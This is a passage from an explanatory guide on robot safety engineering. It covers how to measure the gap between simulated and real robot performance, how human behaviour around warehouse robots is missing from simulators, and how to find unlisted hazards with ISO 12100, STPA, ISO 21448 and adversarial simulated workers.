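After applying the remedies, engineers still need to measure the remaining gap. The most informative method is to run the same policy from the same starting conditions in the simulator and on the real robot. People stay out of the area during these trials because the size of the gap is still unknown.

1. Freeze the policy and the simulator, and note their versions.
2. Define success before the first trial. The choice matters: in *SimRetract* (2026), a study of a robot that takes over a surgical retractor, one policy grasped the instrument in 24 of 50 real trials but kept hold of it in only 8.
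3. Replay some recorded real commands in the simulator and compare the two paths. A large difference is a cheap early warning. A small one covers only the movements in the recording.
4. Draw up starting conditions that deliberately vary whatever the plant cannot hold fixed, such as tote weight, floor moisture, daylight, battery charge and the position of the rack.
5. Run each condition once in simulation and once on the real robot, in random order. Repeat a few real trials exactly, to see how much the result varies by itself.
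6. Sort the pairs by where the policy succeeded, and examine every pair in which the two worlds disagree.

Suppose the plant runs 50 pairs with the invented robot:

| | Real success | Real failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated success** | 39 | 8 |
| **Simulated failure** | 1 | 2 |

The policy succeeds in 47 of 50 simulated trials (94 per cent) and 40 of 50 real ones (80 per cent), a gap of 14 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is about 66 to 90 per cent for the real success rate and roughly 3 to 25 points for the gap.

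The usual test, McNemar's, uses only the nine pairs that disagree, because the pairs that agree give no evidence about whether the simulator or the real world is harder. If neither were harder, each of the nine would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split of 8 to 1 or more extreme, in either direction, would be 20/512, or about 4 per cent. The simulator is therefore probably too easy. If seven of the eight real failures happened on a damp floor, the engineers also know to start with the floor.

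Extra simulated trials take little effort to run, but they make only the simulated result more precise. The real result still depends on the same small number of trials. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) first used identical starting states in simulated and real trials and got wide uncertainty intervals, then narrowed them by simulating 200 random starts.

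*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines real and simulated trials by correcting a large simulated sample with the differences found in the pairs. How much this helps depends on the correlation ρ between paired results. By the standard formula, even unlimited simulation with the best possible weighting leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original variance. The study's average correlations were 0.72 in one experiment and 0.59 in another, which would leave 48 and 65 per cent of the variance. At best, adding simulation was equivalent to about doubling the number of real trials. In the invented example, the correlation is only about 0.3, so the benefit nearly vanishes.

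### What recent transfer tests found

Results from 2026 range from near-perfect transfer to collapse, sometimes within one study. Sun and colleagues tested four robots on tabletop tasks, using control programs that an AI coding agent had written and improved in simulation. These programs were not neural-network policies, but they faced the same sim-to-real gap. *Splat2Act* (2026) tested two learned policies in an office and in a simulated reconstruction of it.

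| Study | What was tested | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Robot 1 | 97% | 91% |
| | Robot 2 | 96% | 95% |
| | Robot 3 | 80% | 76% |
| | Robot 4 | 84% | 33% |
| *Splat2Act* | Policy 1 | 8 of 12 (67%) | 23 of 36 (64%) |
| | Policy 2 | 6 of 12 (50%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |

Sun and colleagues count 223 successes in 280 real trials across all four robots, or 80 per cent. That average would mislead a buyer of the fourth robot, which did slightly better than the third in simulation but less than half as well in real trials.

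The *Splat2Act* figures are only weakly reassuring, because 8 successes in 12 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 35 to 90 per cent. One policy did better on the real robot than in the simulator, possibly because the robot's soft gripper and rubber fingertips held objects that would have slipped in the simulator.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies on a small, inexpensive arm and in a simulated copy of it. The simulator ranked the policies in the right order but overstated every policy's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. The policy succeeded only in simulation in 57 paired episodes and only on the real arm in 10. On one task of putting objects in a bin, the score was 9 out of 9 in simulation and 3 out of 9 on the real arm. A simulator like this is good for choosing between policies, but a plant deciding whether a policy is good enough needs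 its success rate on the real robot.

### Sixty totes an hour in Erlangen

The invented robot's job closely resembles one tested at a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. Humanoid (2026), a London company, announced in January that its wheeled HMND 01 Alpha robot had completed a two-week trial there. The robot took totes from a stack and carried them to a conveyor, where human operators collected them. Siemens (2026) adds that Humanoid used Nvidia's simulation software for development and for training policies. Neither company gives a success rate in simulation, so outsiders cannot calculate the gap between simulated and real performance.

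The published figures are 60 tote moves an hour, uptime of more than 8 hours and a success rate above 90 per cent. Together they suggest

60 × 8 = 480 moves, with up to 0.10 × 480 = 48 failures.

If the figure of 60 moves an hour counts only completed moves, the robot could have made up to 533 attempts and failed up to 53 of them, though the true numbers may be much lower.

The calculation also assumes that the robot worked for the whole eight hours, which Humanoid does not claim. The company lists uptime separately from "continuous autonomous task execution for more than 30 minutes", and a robot can be switched on and ready without moving totes. The Next Web (2026) combined the two figures and reported more than eight hours of autonomous handling. If the 30 minutes meant 30 moves without a failure, a robot with exactly 90 per cent success and independent moves would have a 0.9³⁰, or about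 4 per cent, chance of achieving it. The robot therefore probably either did considerably better than 90 per cent or was allowed to continue the run after a failed move.

None of these numbers measures danger. Humanoid does not explain what happened in the failed moves. A tote left on the stack costs a few seconds, while one dropped beside an operator could break a foot. A successful move may be dangerous too, if the robot brushes past somebody on the way. For each move,

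P(dangerous event) = P(failure) × P(dangerous event | failure) + P(success) × P(dangerous event | success),

and a success rate supplies only P(success) and P(failure).

Suppose one policy for the invented robot succeeds in 90 per cent of the 480 moves in a shift, and all 48 failures leave the tote safely on the rack. A second policy succeeds in 99 per cent, but half of its roughly five failures drop a tote in the aisle, and on 2 per cent of its successful trips the robot drives at full speed within arm's length of a pedestrian. The second policy causes about 12 dangerous events per shift, while the first causes none.

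Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, therefore count reliability as evidence of safety only if a study ties it to fewer hazards or unsafe states. A stricter definition of success helps a little, but it covers only the side effects that its writer thought of. In Hickok's benchmark, a placement episode fails if the robot shifts any other object by more than an inch (2.5 cm). By contrast, Sun and colleagues found that a program that knocked a carton flat scored 100 per cent under a loosely worded criterion.

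The trial log should therefore separately record drops, unplanned contacts, protective stops and the closest approach to a person or a stand-in dummy, for successful moves as well as failed ones. Showing that serious harm is rare takes far more than 480 moves, and the number of incident-free shifts required must be calculated separately.

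## Identify the human behaviour that simulation leaves out

The paired test kept people out of the area, so its results cover floors, motors and totes but not human behaviour, such as an assembler rushing to a late break. In the aisle, much of what happens to the robot starts with a decision by someone nearby. Before a plant relies on simulated crossings, its engineers need to know what the simulated people could do and what real staff do that the simulation left out.

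### How simulators represent people

According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators typically reduce people to agents with predefined motion patterns and basic reactions to the robot, because real behaviour depends on context and is often irrational. A pedestrian in such an aisle might be an upright shape that walks from door to door and steps aside when the robot comes close. A policy can exploit that reaction, much as AIREC's policies exploited a wheelchair that could not tip. If every simulated pedestrian steps aside, a robot that never slows down finishes sooner and hits nobody, so training will favour it.

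A more elaborate method gives the simulated person a goal. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, describe models in which the person chooses whichever actions earn them the most reward, given what the robot does:

a_H = arg max R_H(s₀, a_R, a_H).

Here s₀ is the starting situation, a_R and a_H are the robot's and the person's actions, and R_H is the person's total reward. The modelled person responds to whatever the robot does, but always by the same rule, and only for goals that an engineer wrote into R_H. A goal such as reaching the canteen without a collision is easy to write down, but few engineers would think to add that the person may want to find out whether the robot really stops.

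Engineers can also take movements from recordings of real people, or from a model that generates body motion from a written description. Recorded motion looks natural but does not respond to the robot. Generated motion is more varied, and a recent benchmark tests how well current policies handle it.

### What HRIBench tested

*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 13 simulated tasks in which a robot arm works with or around a person. The person plays one of three roles. An instructor shows the robot what to do, for example by pointing. A collaborator hands something over or handles an object together with the robot. An intruder gets in the way.

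Each episode follows a script that sets out the role, the goal, the timing, a range of human movements and the conditions for success. A language model wrote the scripts and another model generated the movements. Software and human inspectors then removed faulty episodes, such as those in which a body passed through an object or the steps came in the wrong order. Of 2,000 generated trajectories, 786 (39 per cent) passed. For each task, the team used 50 to adapt the policies and kept 10 for testing.

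Two of the tested policies, GR00T N1.5 and π0.5, are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. ACT is a smaller network that learns from demonstrations.

| Role of the simulated person | GR00T N1.5 | π0.5 | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructor | 53% | 53% | 43% |
| Collaborator | 50% | 46% | 37% |
| Intruder | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each policy's intruder score is consistent with 3 successes in 30 episodes. With so few episodes, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent, so the identical scores don't show that the three policies are equally good, though all performed poorly. The policies kept the task's steps in the right order in every intruder episode, but they often failed because they continued with the original plan after the person interfered. This brought the arm unsafely close to the person or left the task in disarray.

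Liu and colleagues also ran GR00T N1.5 on a small real arm. Trained on 20 real demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 3 of 30 trials, and in none of the 10 with an intruder. When the team trained it first on simulated episodes of the same tasks and then on the same real demonstrations, it succeeded in 13 of 30, including 4 of the 10 with an intruder. Training on simulated episodes that include people can therefore help a policy, but this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the simulated people and how much from the extra training.

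According to its limitations section, the benchmark should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation. Its avatars cannot capture the full variability and ambiguity of human behaviour, and it only approximates physical contact. For a plant with an open aisle, the fixed schedule of interruptions matters more. The schedule is set before the policy runs so that every policy faces the same interruptions. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the intruder interferes in the same way however often the robot has given way to him.

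### Events the simulator has no variable for

Suppose the engineers simulate the invented robot's aisle with pedestrians who have a position, a direction and a speed, all drawn at random. Staff in the real aisle push carts, and sometimes leave one standing while they fetch something. The simulator contains no carts. If E is the event "someone parks a cart in front of the moving robot", then

P_sim(E) = 0,

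and the expected number of such events in N runs is N × 0 = 0, however large N is.

If the simulator can produce an event with a probability p of one in a million per crossing, the chance of seeing it at least once in N crossings is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. That is 63 per cent after a million crossings and over 99 per cent after five million. More computing time therefore helps to find rare events, but not events that the simulator cannot produce. Domain randomisation doesn't help with those either, since it can make pedestrians faster or slower but cannot add a cart.

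The reasoning is sound, but a robot may still be prepared for a human behaviour that its simulator left out. The humanoid walking simulator contained nobody who could bump into the robot, but its random shoves may have prepared the policy for a bump. A robot that has learned to stop for pallets may also stop for a cart. But the pallet is a poor substitute where it differs from the cart. The simulated pallet was in place before the robot set off, whereas a person leaves the cart a metre ahead of a moving robot and later comes back for it.

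A simulator can also produce unscripted events by combining variables it already has. For example, a forklift might swing round a stopped robot towards a second pedestrian. Engineers can even steer virtual people towards such accidents. The argument applies only to events that no combination of the existing variables can produce.

And of course engineers can add carts. But somebody has to know that carts are relevant, and that knowledge comes from watching the aisle.

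Watching workers often reveals quite ordinary behaviour. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* reports five small studies at Amazon warehouses. In one, a researcher spent a shift training to move carts, with no robots present. Most walkways were 1.2 to 1.8 m wide, and a full cart nearly filled them. Workers followed a well-understood rule that whoever could move most easily gave way, so a person with empty hands made room for a loaded pallet jack, and a loaded pallet jack made room for a cart. They guessed where others were heading from what they were carrying, since empty pallet jacks usually went towards the centre of the building and full ones towards the loading docks. Some workers made U-turns to avoid passing others.

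Workers were trained to use voice and hand signals at intersections, but they rarely did. Simulated workers based on the training material would therefore signal too often. To reproduce the passing rules, the simulator would need variables for each person's load, how hard it is to steer and what it indicates about their destination, as well as their position, direction and speed.

### People who learn what the robot does

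Even a perfect record of the aisle before the robot arrived would describe an aisle without a robot. Let h be what a person does and s the situation in the aisle. Data gathered beforehand can provide P(h | s). In operation, the plant needs

P(h | s, π, k),

where π is the robot's policy and k is the number of times the person has already met it. No recording made before installation contains any data for k greater than zero.

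The World Economic Forum's *The 5 stages of acceptance as robots enter the workforce* (2018) reports that warehouse staff start to experiment with robots within a few hours of the robots arriving. Most commonly, they jump out in front of a robot to see whether it will stop, and some use obstacles to block its path. The novelty wears off after a few days or weeks. This account is anecdotal and gives no counts, but it is plausible.

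Suppose the invented robot always yields. In the first week, people who cross in front of it leave an average gap of 2.5 m, and the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. The robot needs about 0.83 m to stop from full speed on a dry floor, and roughly 1 crossing in 380 leaves less than that. By the third month, staff have learned that the robot always waits, and the average gap has shrunk to 1.5 m with the same spread. About 1 crossing in 8 is now too close, some 50 times as many as before. Most of these people would still get across in time because they are moving too, but the robot could not stop in time if one of them stumbled.

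The policy, the brakes and the floor are the same in both months, so a simulator that uses the first week's gaps would still predict 1 in 380. Staff also have a reason to park carts in the robot's lane, because the robot waits and the carts hold up nothing else.

Haney, Ammons and Choi ran the most relevant recent experiment on whether people adapt like this, published in 2026 as *Perceived safety during human-robot interaction with an autonomous mobile robot*. They recruited 56 adults who had worked in places such as factories, warehouses or stockrooms, and put them in a virtual warehouse projected onto three walls and a floor. In each of 18 trials, the participant took a box from a shelf and loaded it onto a mobile robot that drove up to the loading point. The trials covered every combination of three robot heights, three speeds and two layouts, in random order.

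Over the trials, surprise and mental workload fell, trust rose and people loaded the box faster. Fear, walking speed and distance did not change, but this is only weak evidence against the idea that people become less careful. The team analysed the *greatest* distance between person and robot during the approach, which is a poor measure of how close people were willing to get. The virtual room was also only about 4 m wide, and fear was already near the bottom of its scale.

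Sagheb and colleagues measured people's behaviour, though they studied drivers rather than factory workers. Forty-five participants online and ten at a steering wheel met a simulated autonomous car 36 times on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car tried to make them slow down, for instance by merging in front of them. This worked at first, but by the last encounter the online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often than at the start, and those at the wheel got significantly further along the road. The exception was the online roundabout, where people had rarely yielded even at the start. The drivers at the wheel had practised without the autonomous car until they scored like experts, which makes it less likely that they were simply getting better at the game.

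The car in this experiment was pushy, unlike the timid invented robot. The study suggests that people may drive aggressively around a car that always yields, but only as an illustration, not a finding. Its participants also risked only points. Still, the experiment shows that a fixed model of human reactions can go out of date within 36 encounters, and a busy assembler might have that many with the invented robot in a day.

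In two shorter studies, people grew more comfortable with a robot over repeated encounters. In *More Than a Feeling*, a 2021 laboratory experiment, people let a robot come within 0.35 m on average in the first trial and 0.19 m in the second. Their reported trust in the robot did not predict the distance, so a plant should measure the distance directly instead of using trust questionnaires. *Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* found that ratings of perceived safety rose from 3.91 to 4.27 between the first and second four-minute sessions with a robot arm, then levelled off.

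Some changes in people's behaviour need no learning. *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor* (2018) compared groups of 11 people walking with no robot, a slow one and a fast one. According to Haney and colleagues' summary, people walked more slowly as the robot moved faster.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a robot's behaviour. When a robot in one of the Amazon studies stopped for no apparent reason, a worker concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, despite having no information about whether it could detect people. Fraune and Knepper mention that reflective floors sometimes registered as obstacles, so at least some unexplained stops may have been errors that workers could mistake for caution.

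None of these experiments followed factory staff for weeks. Together they give good reason to distrust behavioural data collected before the robot arrived, but they don't provide a figure that an engineer could put into a simulator for a particular aisle.

Simulations can, in principle, include people who adapt to the robot. Sagheb and colleagues propose a model in which a person has a hidden strategy that changes with experience. In tests with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving a simulated car, robots that allowed for such changes maintained their influence on people over more than 25 encounters better than robots using existing methods. Engineers still have to learn how quickly people in their own plant change and in which direction. If they then retrain the policy on the new behaviour, the robot will act differently and people may change again.

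### What robust policies, video and virtual reality add

A robust policy can handle some events that it never saw in simulation. For example, a robot that stops for anything solid in its path does not need to know what a cart is. This means a gap in the simulator is not always a danger on the factory floor, but the example doesn't show which gaps are harmless. The intruder results in HRIBench are a reason for caution, because the policies usually failed even after adapting to 50 examples of each task, although they controlled robot arms, not vehicles in an aisle.

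Kim and colleagues distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical support, and empirical evidence that a method tends to work. If a robot copes with ten surprises, that is empirical evidence about those ten. The engineers should use a dummy and an unattended cart to stage surprises on the real factory floor, choosing ones they deliberately left out of training, and record how close the robot comes to the dummy or cart each time.

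Engineers can use video to simulate behaviour they would not have thought to list. People filmed at work crouch, drop things, double back and stop to talk, and a model trained on the footage can reproduce these actions. This answers the missing-variable argument, but only for behaviour that the camera recorded. If someone kneels in the robot's lane once in 20,000 crossings on average, footage of 5,000 crossings has a 78 per cent chance of containing no kneeling. The learned simulators of a four-legged robot had the same problem because they were trained on recordings that contained no falls.

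Filtering the generated behaviour can remove more of what real workers do. HRIBench's filter discarded episodes with steps in the wrong order, which is sensible for a benchmark, but real workers sometimes do things in the wrong order. Footage from before the robot's arrival also can't show how workers adapt to it. To check a video-trained model, the plant has to film the aisle again once the robot is running and compare the gaps, speeds and postures with those the model generates.

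Virtual reality puts real people into the simulation, so nobody has to script their behaviour. It also allows close encounters that no plant should stage with a 100 kg machine. Haney and colleagues cite earlier work in which people responded to virtual robots much as they did to physical ones. Their own experiment shows that the method is useful for choosing a robot's route. At 1.5 m/s, the invented robot's top speed, participants rated their surprise at 1.72 out of 6 when they and the robot came round the end of a shelf, compared with 1.28 on a straight path.

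The study does not show how people behave when they could get hurt, because the participants knew that the robot could not harm them. The paper recommends reading the results as differences between conditions, not as absolute levels of safety. A 90-minute session also leaves out the impatience that can build when someone waits for the same robot every day for months.

The plant needs the real aisle for that, but not necessarily the learned policy. In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026), a hidden operator drove a robot in a hallway past volunteers who believed it was driving itself. A plant could do the same at low speed, with an operator who always yields and can stop the robot at once, and measure whether the gaps shrink over several weeks. The plant would need to tell staff that it was recording them, which will make some of them behave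 better.

### A checklist of omitted behaviour for one site

The engineers should draw up the list with people who use the aisle, including cleaners, agency workers and the night shift. The list below is for the invented robot, and two of its entries come from studies outside factories. *Walking with Robots* (2026) recounts earlier research in which passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow and people cleared space for robots. Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2025) observed in *How do Humans take an Object from a Robot* that people changed how they took objects from a robot after repeated handovers.

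| Behaviour to look for | How to find it on site | What to add to the simulation and the floor test |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting in front because the robot yields | Measure crossing gaps every week | People whose gaps shrink with each encounter |
| Parking carts in the lane | Walk the aisle at the busiest hour; ask where carts wait | Obstacles that appear while the robot is moving, and owners who return for them |
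| Testing or blocking the robot | Ask shift leaders during the first weeks | Sudden entry at close range |
| Informal rules for passing | Push a cart for a shift | Loads of different weights, and people who expect the robot to give way to the heavier one |
| Signals that people no longer use | Compare the training manual with an hour of observation | People who neither signal nor look up |
| Kneeling, reaching and picking things up | Check cleaning and maintenance logs; note what gets dropped | Low postures, and hands near the wheels and grippers |
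| Helping a robot that has stopped | Watch who approaches it, and from which side | People who push it, lift off its tote or clear its path |
| Taking totes differently with practice | Film handovers on the first day and again after a month | Earlier, later and harder pulls |
| Wrong beliefs about what the robot detects | Ask staff what makes it stop | People who rely on a reaction the robot does not have |
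| Newcomers among experienced staff | Check agency rosters and visitor records | A hesitant person next to several who no longer hesitate |

For each entry, the engineers note whether the simulator can produce the behaviour, whether anyone has seen it in the aisle, and which floor test covers it. They should also date the list and repeat the exercise after about a month of operation, because the people who helped with the first version had not yet worked beside the robot.

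## Search for hazards that nobody has listed

A checklist of human behaviour covers only what somebody has seen or thought of. Engineers can test every item on it and still miss an emergent hazard, because no single item describes it. They can look for such hazards on paper, in simulation and in the factory aisle.

### Start with the ordinary list

Most machine builders start from ISO 12100, the basic international standard for assessing the risks of machinery. *Hazard Analysis of Collaborative Human-Robot Systems* (Huck, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop. Engineers set out the machine's limits (its purpose, its surroundings, who operates it and how people might misuse it), list the hazards, estimate the risk of each from its severity and likelihood, and decide which risks are too high. They then add safeguards and repeat the process, because a safeguard can introduce new hazards.

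Suppose the example robot waits to cross the forklift lane by standing on the walkway at its edge, with its arms at chest height. ISO 12100 prescribes no scoring formula, so the plant multiplies severity by likelihood, each rated from 1 to 4. A pedestrian bumping into the arms has a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 4, for a score of 8. The engineers train the policy to roll forward and make room whenever someone approaches, which cuts the likelihood to 1 and the score to 2. The listed hazard now appears resolved, but the front half of the robot stands in the forklift lane each time it makes room.

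A careful team might notice an unlisted hazard on its second pass, but the procedure doesn't guarantee it, because ISO 12100 leaves the finding of hazards mostly to brainstorming and experience, guided by generic checklists. *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction* (Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers rely heavily on expertise and precedent, and that work shared between people and robots offers few precedents. The paper's own taxonomy can miss hazards too. Its tables cover collisions, dropped parts, electrical faults and failed coordination between robot and operator, but have no row for a forklift driver who is just passing through.

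Longer lists are of limited help because hazards can arise from combinations of listed items. A list of 20 people, machines and conditions contains 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the forklift problem involves three items: the robot, the pedestrian and the forklift. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) gives another example of an emergent hazard, in which warehouse robots each behave correctly but together block one another. Odinokov and Yavorskiy, who work for a firm called SafePi.ai, propose generating training data from a complete inventory of everything that needs protection. That inventory is also a list, however, and they illustrate the idea with an imaginary kindergarten robot but do not test it.

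### Trace the control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) with such accidents in mind. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) contrasts it with older methods, designed to predict accidents from isolated component failures. STPA analysts treat an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or device gave a command that was wrong for the situation or failed to give one that was needed.

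The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, in this case an injury to anyone in the aisle. They then describe the state that could lead to it: a moving forklift is closer to a person, or to the robot, than the distance it needs to stop. The robot counts because a forklift could push it into somebody. If the forklift travels at 2.5 m/s, the driver reacts in one second and the brakes slow it at 2 m/s², that distance is

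2.5 × 1 + 2.5² / (2 × 2) ≈ 4.1 m.

Next, they draw the control loops. Each loop has a controller, something it controls, and the information it acts on. People are controllers too.

| Controller | Controls | Acts on | Lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | The robot's base and arms | Sensor readings of the pedestrian | A view of the forklift behind the end of the rack |
| Forklift driver | The forklift | The sight of a robot standing still | Any sign that the robot is about to move |
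| Pedestrian | Their own steps | The sight of the robot making room | A view of the forklift, which the robot blocks |
| Shift supervisor | Speed limits and traffic rules | Accident reports | Reports of near misses |

The right-hand column already describes most of the accident. To make that description precise, the analysts ask in what circumstances each command would be unsafe. STPA has four standard questions for this, applied here to the command "roll forward to make room".

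| Question | Unsafe case |
|---|---|
| What if the command is missing? | The robot stays put, and the pedestrian walks round it through the forklift lane |
| What if it comes in the wrong situation? | The robot enters the lane with a forklift 3 m away |
| What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order? | The pedestrian has already stepped into the lane to get past, and the robot follows |
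| What if it ends too soon or lasts too long? | The robot remains in the lane after the pedestrian has gone |

Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios, the reasons why an unsafe command might occur. The robot might enter the lane with a forklift 3 m away because the rack hid the forklift until then, or because a raised tote blocked the side camera. The simulated forklifts may also have always braked in time, so training never penalised the move. A command that is safe when issued can also lead to a hazard. Suppose the lane is clear and the robot rolls forward, but a pedestrian passes so close that the safety controller, a separate computer that can halt the robot, triggers a protective stop. Every device has worked as designed, but the robot is now stuck in the lane as a forklift turns the corner.

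A better camera would deal with the hidden forklift but not with the protective stop. Cancelling the new behaviour would bring back the blocked walkway. The cheapest remedy is probably to move the waiting point back, so that the robot stands clear of both the walkway and the lane and never needs to make room. The engineers would then have to analyse the new waiting point, especially if staff load the rack there.

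STPA still relies on people to draw the diagram. If nobody draws the forklift driver, no amount of questioning will turn up a forklift.

### Four areas, borrowed from cars

ISO 21448, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, deals with road vehicles that cause harm without any fault, because a function that works as designed cannot cope with the situation. An example is a camera in perfect order that faces a low sun. The standard divides scenarios into four areas. For the invented robot, before anyone carried out the STPA, they might have looked like this:

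| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The robot waits while someone walks past on a dry floor | The robot brakes on a damp patch |
| **Unknown** | Someone hangs a jacket on the rack, and the robot drives past it | The robot makes room for a pedestrian and enters a forklift's path |

The examples in the bottom row are known only in hindsight. Engineers can shrink the known hazardous area by redesigning the robot or the aisle, but they have to search for unknown hazards before they can do anything about them. A successful search makes the list of known hazards longer, and a plant manager should treat that as progress.

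The approach in ISO 21448 suits factories well, because learned policies can also cause harm without a fault. But a plant has less evidence to draw on. Carmakers can collect scenarios from whole fleets, while a plant may have one aisle and three robots. However, the plant can talk to almost everyone who uses the aisle, and it can move a waiting point, whereas a carmaker can't move a road junction. Which scenarios are known, and which are hazardous, also changes as staff get used to the robot. ISO 21448 is not a machinery standard, so following it does not replace the ISO 12100 assessment.

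### Set a virtual worker against the robot

Hazard analysis on paper handles geometry and timing poorly. Whether a person can reach round a fence before the robot arm stops depends on centimetres and tenths of a second, which a simulator can calculate. In *adversarial simulation*, a search algorithm steers a virtual worker towards an accident to find flaws in the safeguards.

Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, gave their virtual worker six walking movements and six postures, which combine into 36 possible actions. Each attempt was a sequence of eight actions, each lasting 0.2 seconds. There are 36⁸, or about 2.8 trillion, such sequences, and the team allowed 320 attempts per run.

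With so few attempts, the algorithm needs to know when it is getting warmer. The simulator therefore calculates a danger score:

- F / F_max if the worker touches the robot,
- e^(−d) × F′ / F_max, but never more than 1, if they are within 1.5 m of each other, and
- 0.01 if they are further apart or a barrier fully separates them.

F is the estimated force of the collision, F_max is the limit for that part of the body, F′ is the force that would result if the nearest parts collided, and d is the distance between them in metres. If F′ exceeds the limit by 20 per cent, reducing the distance from 1 m to 0.5 m raises the score from 0.44 to 0.73. The algorithm (Monte Carlo tree search) stores past attempts as a branching tree, returns more often to the branches that scored well, and sometimes tries a new action. It succeeds when it finds a contact whose force could exceed the limit.

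People who had not helped develop the method built six virtual workplaces, each with a deliberate flaw. The team ran the guided search ten times in each and compared it with random movement by the worker.

| Deliberate flaw | Guided search: average attempts (runs that missed the flaw) | Random search: average attempts (runs that missed the flaw) |
|---|---|---|
| Feed opening too close to the robot's path | 16.3 (0) | 37.4 (0) |
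| Sensor mat covers only the front of the cell | 131.6 (1) | 203.4 (4) |
| Reduced speed is safe for arms but not for a head above the table | 83.1 (0) | 115.8 (1) |
| Robot stops too late after someone crosses a light curtain | 14.9 (0) | 28.5 (0) |
| Scanner stops one of two neighbouring robots, and the worker reaches for the other | 69.4 (0) | 174.3 (2) |
| Speed limit ignores the weight of the workpiece | 24.6 (0) | 71.1 (0) |

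The guided search missed the flaw in 1 of 60 runs and the random search in 7 of 60. Those totals alone are not conclusive, since chance would produce a difference at least that large about 6 per cent of the time, but the guided search was also faster in all six workplaces. Its one miss was at the sensor mat, where the worker could reach round the fence on either side. The search settled on the side where the robot moves slowly, which scored fairly high, and never found the dangerous side.

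An earlier paper by the same team, *Simulation-Based Testing for Early Safety Validation of Robot Systems* (2020), reported a clearer result. With three flaws in one cell, random search found the flaw in 14 of 30 runs, while two versions of the guided search found it in 28 and 29.

Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested a robot much more like the invented one, a mobile carrier that delivers parts in a car factory. Ceiling cameras tracked the worker, and the controller predicted where the worker would go and steered the robot away. As a backup, laser scanners stopped the robot if anything entered their fields. This time the virtual worker was trained by reinforcement learning, with up to 20,000 attempts per run. It learned to let the robot pass and then step into a gap between the scanner fields.

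The better of two versions caused more collisions than random movement in 24 of 27 comparisons. It was hardly better at finding different kinds of collision, which matters more to someone looking for unlisted hazards. The team sorted collisions by features such as direction and speed, and by whether the scanner had triggered. Across the six set-ups with scanners, the better version found 38 of 54 possible kinds in total, and random movement found 35.

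The other version learned to tease the robot. It stepped in front, made the robot stop, stepped away so that it restarted, and repeated this until time ran out, because each near miss earned points and a collision would have ended the game. Huck and colleagues stopped this by rewarding only the most dangerous moment of each attempt. This suited their purpose, but warehouse staff are said to tease new robots in much the same way, so a plant should keep such sequences and check what happens when the robot restarts. It should also count collisions in which a worker runs into the moving robot from behind, since the worker can still get hurt. The team left these out because they reveal no flaw in the robot.

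### How far the search reaches

Tests with deliberate flaws show how quickly the algorithm finds flaws its designers already know about. A gearbox assembly station in Huck's thesis, based on one in a German car plant, provides better evidence that it can find new hazards. While reaching for a part, the virtual worker pressed the robot's start button with an elbow, which nobody had planned for. The robot could then have struck the worker's head or hands.

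The simulator could produce this accident because it modeled an elbow, a button and contact between them, but a search cannot find a hazard involving a parked cart if the simulator has no carts. The attempts in the six workplaces also lasted only 1.6 seconds and involved one worker. To find the forklift hazard, the engineers would have to simulate the aisle for longer and let the algorithm control the forklift driver as well as the pedestrian.

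Random search sometimes works better than guided search. At the gearbox station, which had no safeguard to stop the robot, random search found more dangerous sequences. Guided search did better once Huck added a light curtain and shortened its response time, because accidents became rarer and harder to find by chance. Random movement may be enough for a first look at a poorly protected area.

None of these robots ran a learned policy, but the method should suit neural networks because it requires no knowledge of the robot's internal workings. It does assume that the robot always responds in the same way to the same human actions. Noisy sensors break that assumption, so engineers should replay each dangerous sequence many times with different noise. Someone must also judge whether a real person would ever move as they do in the sequence. A search that finds no hazards does not prove that the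 robot is safe.

### Search the aisle

Site methods, by contrast, can reveal hazards that nobody has thought of, because the real aisle contains every cart, hose and short cut. But dangerous moments are rare, and testers are not allowed to provoke them with real people.

The engineers should watch whole shifts before the robot arrives. They should watch again in its first days and after about a month, because the robot changes what people do. They should note who passes, what gets left on the floor, and each time somebody changes course, reaches or waits. They should spend more time watching shift changes, deliveries and cleaning than the quiet hours.

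An observer can also miss infrequent events. Suppose an event happens once a week on average and the plant runs 15 shifts a week. An observer has a 6 per cent chance of seeing it in one shift and a 28 per cent chance in five. A technician who has worked there for ten years has probably seen it hundreds of times.

Interviews with maintenance staff are a quick way to find unlisted hazards. Colleagues knew about the entries into the Michigan die-casting cell and the torn plastic in the Washington warehouse, and an interviewer could have learned of both in an hour. Questions about particular events work better than general ones. For example, an interviewer can ask when someone last cleared a jam without switching off the robot, and what would have happened if it had started. Staff will answer honestly only if the plant promises not to punish them for what they say.

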